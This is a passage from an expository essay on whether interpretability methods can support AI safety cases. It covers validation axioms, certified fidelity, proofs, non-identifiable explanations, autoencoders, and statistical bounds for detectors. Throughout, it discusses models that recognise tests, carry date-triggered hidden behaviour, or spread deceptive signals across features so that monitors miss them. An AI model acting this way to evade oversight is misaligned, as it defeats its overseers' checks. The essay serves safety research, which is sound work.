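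A wrong explanation can also pass. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. If the test data contain only cases where the rule works, an explanation that leaves out the suppressing parts will score better than it should. The team suggests letting an adversary try to lower the explanation's score by adding details to it.

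The worst problem for test recognition is that two features that always occur together in the data, such as being a test and looking like an exam, permit the same swaps and so get the same score.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Both methods judge an explanation by the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They require two translators for each step. One turns the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, such as a list of conditions, and the other turns those variables back into activations. They then set four axioms, each of which may fail on at most a share ε of inputs:

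- *Prefix equivalence.* Run the algorithm from the start up to some step. The result must match what the translator reads from the network at the same point. This forbids an explanation that reaches the right answer by steps the network doesn't take.
- *Component equivalence.* Start a single step from the values the network actually has, and compare the results after that step. This forbids a wrong description of any one part.
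- *Prefix replaceability.* Run the algorithm up to some step, translate the result into activations, and let the network finish. The answer must stay the same. This forbids leaving out information that the later layers need.
- *Component replaceability.* Replace only one part of the network with the matching step of the algorithm. Again the answer must stay the same, which forbids a description that omits something the part contributes.

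The prefix versions are needed because errors build up. Ten steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on half of them, even though each step looks fine on its own. The three claims about induction heads show the same effect in a real network.

Palumbo and colleagues also propose, but do not test, two stricter axioms. The axioms require that a compiler be able to turn the explanation into a network with the same design as the original or, in the stronger version, with exactly the same weights.

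They tested the four axioms on a small transformer that solves a logic puzzle. The transformer reads ten conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", about five variables, and decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all ten. It was right 99.76% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the first half of the network reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second half check the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons fires.

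The team described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron fires if any assignment on its own short list works. The detailed description used decision trees, which allow for assignments that make a neuron less likely to fire. The error rates were:

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons fire | Changes the network's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
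| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Someone who looked only at the answers would choose the simple lists, which are wrong about the neurons far more often. The low error rates for the answers also partly depended on the translator giving each active neuron an artificially high value. Without this boost, the substitution changed 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees.

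The axioms have their own weakness, which is that someone must decide when two intermediate values count as the same. The published explanation of modular addition passed perfectly when the team treated values as equal if they had the same effect later in the computation. When the team instead rounded the values to one decimal place, one step failed on every input.

The verdict also depends on which translators are allowed. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers by checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and someone explains it as checking whether x is greater than y. The two checks are mathematically equivalent, and Palumbo and colleagues note that both causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy give this explanation a perfect score. The axioms reject it only if the translators have to be simple, for example linear, because a more complex translator can do the division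 itself. In practice, the network and the explanation could give different answers for numbers so large that their reciprocals round to the same value.

### How far to trust the score

Researchers compute all these scores from a sample of inputs and swaps, and they often look at the results as they go. Someone who stops testing when the score looks good will tend to report a score that is too high. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an unknown quantity to estimate, like support for a candidate in an opinion poll:

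θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is the score of a single test, between 0 and 1. The true score θ is the average of Y over both distributions, so the researcher must state both first.

If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result puts θ within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.019. This doesn't allow for repeated checking, but the researcher can correct for it by dividing the 5% among all possible stopping points, with 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth. The margin after 5,000 tests then grows to 0.046, but it stays valid however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop.

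Asiaee also uses a method based on betting, which cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the experiments. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value on every test. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rejects the value if the gambler reaches that amount.

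Researchers can also concentrate on the tests they think the explanation will fail. They then weight each result by the test's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the new one. For example, a swap that should come up 1% of the time but comes up 10% of the time gets a weight of one tenth. The weights correct the average for the change in sampling, but concentrating on likely failures didn't save any effort in the experiments. To show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, the best adaptive method needed a median of 118 tests, against 88 for ordinary random sampling. Failures were common in that task, so searching for them helped little.

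The margins don't show whether the declared tests were the right ones. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the reduced network matched the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, it matched the original 68.9% of the time.

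On the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and a circuit of three heads recovered 96.4%. It took 102 tests to certify that the first recovered at least 90%, and 110 to certify the second. Another limit is that these scores count any overshoot as exactly 100%, which hides the prompts on which a circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Testing can also miss unnecessary parts of a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found two published circuits that worked almost as well after 20% of their connections were removed.

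Asiaee is clear that the method estimates a score and doesn't establish that the score captures the network's real mechanism.

### Failures that an average hides

Even a very precise average is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a model follows the counting rule on all prompts except one in 10,000, where it follows a different rule. This lowers the score by at most 0.0001, much less than any of the margins above. A team that drew prompts at random would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the other rule at least once.

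Even a perfect test record leaves room for errors. In the logic puzzle, the first step of the explanation matched the network on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas, if the order of the two variables in each condition is ignored. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is then 0.0000374, or about one in 27,000. For a model that receives a million prompts a day, the same bound would allow 37 failures a day. The bound would also apply only if the prompts came from the same distribution as the tests. They don't in the case of a model that behaves differently once testing is over, which is why such a model is a problem.

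### Proving accuracy over every input

Ruling out rare failures requires a statement about all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses explanations to prove such statements. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to find the exact accuracy by running them all. The researchers wanted to know how much of that computation an explanation could save.

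The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 3, 10, 11, 12, the number 12 gets about 73% of the attention and 11 gets about 21%.

A proof built on this explanation has to assume that every unexplained part of the network takes the values that would do the most damage. Counting the inputs on which the network must still be right gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) assesses the explanation's simplicity by the length of the proof, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. It assesses the explanation's accuracy by how close the guaranteed minimum comes to the network's true accuracy, and notes that the method can grade explanations from any source.

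The average results were:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | No explanation | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| "Sub-cubic" | The whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and a mathematical argument extends the result to the rest.

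The sub-cubic proof guarantees much less because it adds up worst cases that can't all happen together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when another contributes 0, and 0 when the other contributes 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's worst case separately guarantees only 0. Knowing how the parts vary together helps to avoid this loss. Without one trick based on such knowledge, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some other short proofs guaranteed only about 0.0003%.

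Gross and colleagues found that guarantees were stronger in networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. This makes the guarantee a useful measure of how well an explanation fits a network, and a stricter one than a score computed from sampled inputs.

The main obstacle is scaling to larger networks. These networks had one layer with one attention head and no blocks of neurons, and the team still could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. When they simplified each of several multiplied matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, adding layers will make the problem worse. One suggested alternative is to reason about typical errors instead of worst-case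 ones, but then the guarantee would no longer cover every input.

A proof also needs an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for "outputs the largest number", but nobody has written one for "behaves as well with real users as it does in tests".

### Guarantees for a limited set of inputs

A more modest proposal is to certify particular mechanisms on a bounded domain, meaning a precisely defined set of inputs, rather than prove things about everything a model might do. Engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes to the wrong part of memory, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash. The equivalent for a language model might be a proof that a certain group of components can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in the domain. A program called a solver would either prove this or find an input that violates it. A proof would rule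 out even rare violations inside the domain, which a score from sampled inputs can't do. However, solvers handle the attention mechanism in transformers badly, so this approach may require models with a different design.

The dangerous inputs may still lie outside the certified domain. For example, a team could certify a model's test-recognition mechanism on every combination of 1,000 tasks and 1,000 ways of presenting them. The certificate would cover those million prompts exactly, but it would not cover a long conversation with a real user. No one can list all such conversations, and widening the domain to approximate them brings back the heavy computation that made the longer proofs impractical.

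Bounded certification makes more sense where other software can refuse any input outside the domain. If a model only reads forms with five fields and 20 options in each, there are 3.2 million possible forms, and the developer could run them all without needing to understand the model. With ten such fields there are about 10 trillion, and a proof based on a good explanation could start to be worth the effort. A general-purpose assistant accepts any text, so a certificate of this kind could support only a decision to release it for some restricted use.

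## When several explanations pass the same tests

A test score or a proof measures how well one explanation fits a network, but a different explanation might fit just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. Two numbers known only to add up to 10 are not identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit, as do 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely wouldn't show which pair is right.

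*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to interpretability. It defines an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards. Faithfulness, by contrast, is how well a single explanation matches the network. An explanation can be perfectly faithful by every available measure while many others are too. The argument for release would then rest on a false premise, that no other explanation fits as well.

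### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to allow an exhaustive search for explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They asked how the network built XOR out of simpler operations such as AND and OR.

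They looked for circuits by trying every subset of the neurons and connections, deleting everything else, and keeping the 85 subsets that still computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could be performing, and often found more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

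They also searched in the opposite direction, by choosing an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it under interchange interventions. They had counted 56 ways to build XOR with up to three levels of simpler operations, but they tried only two algorithms on this network. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

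These totals overstate the problem in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and only place it in different neurons. XOR is also an easy test to pass, since it has only four cases. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations, so a richer task may rule out more explanations. But the searches also missed some explanations, such as those that spread one operation over several neurons. And in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

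Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it is hard to see why we should reject a completely different algorithm just because it needs one extra neuron.

Someone who is sure which algorithm a network implements may still not know where in the network it is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily settle where the network represents each variable. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the same circuit can be aligned with the same algorithm in several ways.

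### A mapping that does the algorithm's work

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and then map it back. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the theory doesn't require that. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

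The network that adds three digits can show roughly why:

1. Suppose that each of the 1,000 possible inputs produces a different list of activations at some layer. The list then works as a serial number for the input.
2. A complicated enough map can look up the serial number, add the first two digits, and put the subtotal in a slot of its own.
3. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, a researcher changes this slot from 3 to 9. The algorithm now answers 12.
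4. The map has to turn the altered slots back into activations. As long as some activations at this layer make the network answer 12, the map can pick those.

The swap succeeds even if the network never computes a subtotal, because the map computes it. The two main assumptions are that the layer preserves all the information about the input (step 1) and can still lead to any answer (step 4).

The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found matches in networks that can't. Their task was to choose the right name in sentences about people like Mary and John, and the algorithm they tested checks the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, Pythia language models that had random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all. During training, a model with 410 million parameters began to learn the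 task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most complicated map gave a nearly perfect match throughout. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In another task, one algorithm never scored much above 50%, even with a non-linear map. The map exceeded 99% only when the team reduced its training data to 1,000 examples and scored it on those same examples, which it could memorise.

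The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if the mapping between physical and computational states is loose enough, almost anything implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the theorem as an even stronger argument of this type.

### Ways to limit the mapping

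The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training two networks to compute the same condition with different algorithms. One used "(A and B) or (B and C)", and the other used the equivalent "B and (A or C)", which has different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the correct algorithm matched each network perfectly, while the wrong one matched on about 75% of swaps in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched both networks almost perfectly.

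This is good evidence that the restriction helps, but the test conditions were favourable because training had placed the intermediate values in particular neurons, where a linear map could easily find them. A linear search could miss something a model encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols this way. They knew of no non-linearly encoded variable in a pretrained language model, though most of the work they cite looked only for linear encodings.

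Researchers could instead prefer the simplest map that works. In the experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the map seems to be tied to something about the network. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map. Researchers argued about the same trade-off for probes and never settled it.

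A third reply is that a map should work on new inputs. The original test sentences were new, but they contained names that the map had seen in training. With entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer matched the random network, but it still matched the trained network perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names is therefore a good way to detect a map that has memorised its data. It may not help much in choosing between two algorithms for a trained network, since both versions of the and/or rule passed on fresh data.

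Geiger and colleagues accept the unrestricted definition as a minimal account of what it means to implement an algorithm, but deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains its behaviour. In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, provided the child can tell up from down. A good explanation supports predictions like this about new inputs, which a map that works by looking up known inputs cannot do. The right restriction therefore depends on what one wants to predict, which for a safety team is how the model will treat real users.

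### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers choose how many features the dictionary contains, and different choices give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one.

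Leask and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders. They found that a feature from a large dictionary often splits into features from a smaller one, much as "chemistry exam" might split into "chemistry" and "exam". So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the features in the larger ones are not basic units. The researchers still think autoencoders can be useful, and suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

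Lin and Liu draw a stronger conclusion, that if no single dictionary is correct, attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. This seems too strong, because if steering along a direction makes a model more careful, it does so no matter which dictionary the direction came from. The result is more damaging to claims about what a feature is. A team might label a feature "recognises tests" and then find that a larger dictionary has separate features for exam formatting, grading instructions and fictional company names. The team would then have to find out which of these features affects the model's behaviour.

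### Explanations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in sentences, so it needs no dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. Training works like this:

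1. Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own description of a new list of activations, h.
3. The reconstructor sees only this description and produces its best estimate, ĥ.
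4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². An extra penalty helps to keep the text readable.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

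This procedure doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing the truth. The reconstructor only needs text it can decode, and false sentences can work as a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial guesses, some runs began producing garbled text even as the score improved. They found little sign of a hidden code in the finished NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't make these less common.

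Other researchers tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that differed only in those guesses. In one version, every guess ended with the opinion that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies doesn't help with reconstruction. In another version, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text.

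| | Ordinary guesses | Deliberately false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after learning from the guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after learning from the guesses | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing the activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the statements from the NLA with false guesses were implausible. A statement counted as plausible if another language model judged it to be true of the text. Training also made the ordinary NLA's statements less plausible.

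False descriptions could work so well for at least two reasons. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and that word seems to carry much of the information. An NLA whose initial guesses covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

The experiment used a small, fairly old model and limited data, and Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims more often. Its claims were correct 64% of the time about a text's theme and 24% of the time about details. But its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the NLA trained on falsehoods, so the score is a poor guide to which descriptions are true.

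Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for general themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. They derived this advice from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. It is harder to establish whether the advice also works for claims about what the model is thinking, so independent checks matter most for those claims. The team did find that editing a description and steering the model with the result could change its output in the expected direction.

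### What authors would have to disclose

High scores for matching, steering or reconstruction all leave room for rivals, hence the slogan "Validation is not identification". Lin and Liu want authors to state the assumptions that connect a good score to a causal claim, and list the main ones for each method:

| Method | Typical evidence | Assumptions to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The output changes. | The circuit includes every relevant path. The patch doesn't open a dormant one. The measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. |
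| Sparse autoencoders | Steering a feature changes behaviour. | The dictionary recovers the model's own features and misses none that matter. Each feature stands for one concept and doesn't split further. |
| Matching an algorithm | The network and the algorithm agree after swaps. | The correspondence holds under intervention. The search found a real match and not an artefact. |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation changes behaviour. | The concept sits in a small part of the network. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

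Under their proposal, a paper's abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text would list the assumptions with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, it would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a statement of what finding would count against it. It would also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. This last requirement would be especially useful in a safety case, where a team might have to write, for example, that if its patch activated a dormant path, its monitor may be tracking a signal that the model doesn't normally use.

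The audits behind the proposal are weaker than the proposal. One person coded the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu had selected deliberately rather than at random. Six discussed some of their assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and another three did so with caveats. The remaining two separated the questions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

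Two people independently assessed a further 30 papers, reading only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They found that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about identification, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they could hardly have found one without reading the full papers. Their ratings of how well a paper disclosed its assumptions matched in only 57% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

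Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and don't offer the figures as estimates for the whole field. They also consider the objection that disclosure could become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should check whether the assumptions and tests are substantive. Their case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

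### Whether a decision needs the one true explanation

A safety team may not have to eliminate every rival explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An engineer can use either without deciding which is true.

Suppose a team has two explanations of why a model is more careful on tests. One is that the model counts signs of a test and becomes careful when it finds three. The other is that each sign makes it slightly more careful. If the team removes all these signs from its tests, both explanations predict that the model will treat the tests like ordinary requests, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour in use. An experiment could show whether there is a threshold, but the team's safety judgement doesn't depend on the result.

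In other cases the remaining explanations differ in a way that affects the safety judgement. Suppose all the tests look like exams and the model behaves well on them. Exam formatting may make the model careful, or the model may recognise tests from many cues, including formatting. The team rewrites the tests as casual chats, and the model still behaves well. This is reassuring if formatting was the cause, but if the model recognises tests in other ways, it may have recognised these too, and the result is weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. The team has to tell the two explanations apart before it can rely on the new tests. It could do this by checking whether the model is just as careful with exam-style questions collected from real users.

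In this case too, the team can do without a complete account of the model, but it needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. The standard "all surviving explanations support the same conclusion" therefore looks attractive, since it is less demanding than finding the true explanation and seems to be enough for the decision.

A team can only compare the explanations it has thought of. Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively because their networks had only a few neurons, but nobody can do that for a language model. If any map between the model and an explanation is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that the explanations that pass can include any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the model on the tested inputs, such as one that behaves well until a certain date and badly afterwards.

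Allowing only linear maps would eliminate many rivals, but not necessarily an algorithm that behaves differently after a certain date. If every test prompt has an earlier date, the variable "the date has passed" is false in every run, and swapping its value between runs changes nothing. The team could rule the algorithm out by testing later dates, but only if it suspected that dates mattered. It could also reject the algorithm as needlessly complicated, but that would mean assuming the model has no hidden trigger, which is part of what the safety case is supposed to show.

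## Showing that a danger is absent, in testing and in use

Suppose two teams each search a model for a mechanism that makes it behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The first team finds one, so it can turn the mechanism up or down, watch the behaviour change, and let other researchers repeat the experiment. The second team finds nothing to experiment on. Its model may have no such mechanism, or the search may have missed it.

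How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the search misses a dangerous mechanism. If 100 of 1,000 models have the mechanism, a search that finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm will pass 900 harmless models and 20 dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the search. That chance falls to 0.1% if the search finds the mechanism 99% of the time, but only to 7.2% if it finds it 30% of the time. Audits of models with planted behaviours give a rough idea of the miss rate, but a mechanism that arose by itself in training may be harder to find than one researchers planted.

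### A brain scan for AI, and the case against relying on it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for a search that rarely misses problems in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that developers grow models rather than design them, so training could produce a tendency to deceive people that nobody intended. He considers behaviour poor evidence about this because a deceptive model would also deceive its testers. He compares testing for deceit by talking to the model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also assumes that progress in finding features and circuits will continue, and hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deceit, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

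Amodei conceded that the field was far from this. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be 3% at most. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda once found this kind of argument convincing, but has since written, in a personal capacity, that interpretability probably won't provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. Current tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because nobody has a complete, correct account of a real model's workings to check against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that something as important as deception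 would be among the tidier mechanisms, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Nanda doesn't see how anyone could prove that a deception mechanism is absent, and he doesn't know whether they would first have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

He also concedes that behavioural tests have equally deep problems, that interpretability can add useful evidence, and that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods he can't foresee. He acknowledges that Amodei never called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception, which was the claim he set out to refute.

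The two positions are closer than they sound, because they use different standards. Amodei wants to find most problems, while Nanda is asking for something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A scan that found 90% of dangerous mechanisms would meet Amodei's standard, but its miss rate would be 100 times too high for Nanda's.

They do disagree about how fast the methods will improve, and expectations in the field have since become more modest. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's, and that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, agents and long chains of reasoning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still argues that looking inside a model could in principle reveal what it would do in situations nobody can test, but he presents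 this as one of several independent safeguards.

### What the tools leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder splits a list of activations x into two parts:

x = x̂ + e

The first part, x̂, is what it rebuilds from its features, and e is the error. Researchers can label the features, but the error has no labels. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports figures for a related tool, which builds one dictionary for two versions of a model to find out what further training changed. Its dictionaries explained between 72% and 80% of the variance, leaving 20–28% in the error. In one case, 64% of the features were dead, meaning they were almost never active.

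Even a much better score wouldn't rule out a rare danger. If a signal for "testing is over" is on in a share p of cases and shifts the activations by a distance d, it adds about p(1 − p)d² to their variance. Even if the shift is very large, with d² equal to the variance from everything else combined, a signal that is on once in 10,000 cases accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance. A dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variance could leave it out entirely. This fits the earlier result from Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders explained most of the variance in artificial data but missed most of the true features.

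Part of the error also seems to differ in kind from the features. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict about half of the error vector from the original activations with a linear formula. The remaining error appeared to contain fewer features the autoencoder had not learned, so a larger dictionary may not reduce it much. This remaining error still caused a proportional share of the damage when they put the reconstruction back into the model.

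That damage is worth measuring separately, because a reconstruction can be numerically close to the original and still change what the model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a block of neurons, with simplified versions of the neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was within the range of the simplified neurons' errors, but substituting the transcoders into the model changed its predictions substantially more.

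One could delete the errors, which are the unexplained part of the model, and deploy only the explained part. This would remove any dangerous mechanism in the errors. But the resulting model would be less capable, and its features may carry information that isn't in their labels, for instance in exactly how strongly each one is active.

The explained part could also contain a danger that is spread across many features. A plan to deceive might appear as slightly higher activations in 50 features with labels like "politeness" and "hypothetical questions", each still within its normal range. Someone who checked the features one at a time for unusually high activations would see nothing wrong. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

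Most searches also cover only part of the network. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet described one middle layer, where a mechanism that starts in a later layer might leave no trace. A report that a search found nothing should therefore list the layers, components and tokens the search covered, and give the share of each it explained.

### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

A team can also simply count. It runs the model on n prompts, checks each run for the dangerous signal or behaviour, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

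(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. Here is how likely the same clean record would be at various true rates:

| True failure rate | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,333 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
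| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

So the record is very strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000 uses, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000. The team would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that every failure is detected. If the team produced its 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the team has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. If its detector misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

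This bound, like certified error bounds on an explanation, depends most on the assumption that the test prompts are a random sample of real use.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

A detector that watches a model in use has to cope with huge numbers of harmless cases. Take one that catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, and assume that one case in 100,000 is bad. In 10 million cases:

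- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are good, and the detector flags about 10,000 of them.

Only about 1% of the alarms are correct (95 of about 10,095). If one case in 1,000 were bad, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. So nobody can interpret an alarm without some idea of how common the danger is.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is already good. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The design they selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests.

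A detector is still useful if only 1% of its alarms are correct. It cuts 10 million cases to about 10,000 and makes bad ones about 1,000 times more common among them, so a slower, more careful check becomes practical. But a developer shouldn't act on its alarms alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about ten alarms in the first 10,000 uses of a perfectly safe model, enough to trigger the withdrawal rule in Roger Grosse's sketch.

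### Detectors on unfamiliar inputs

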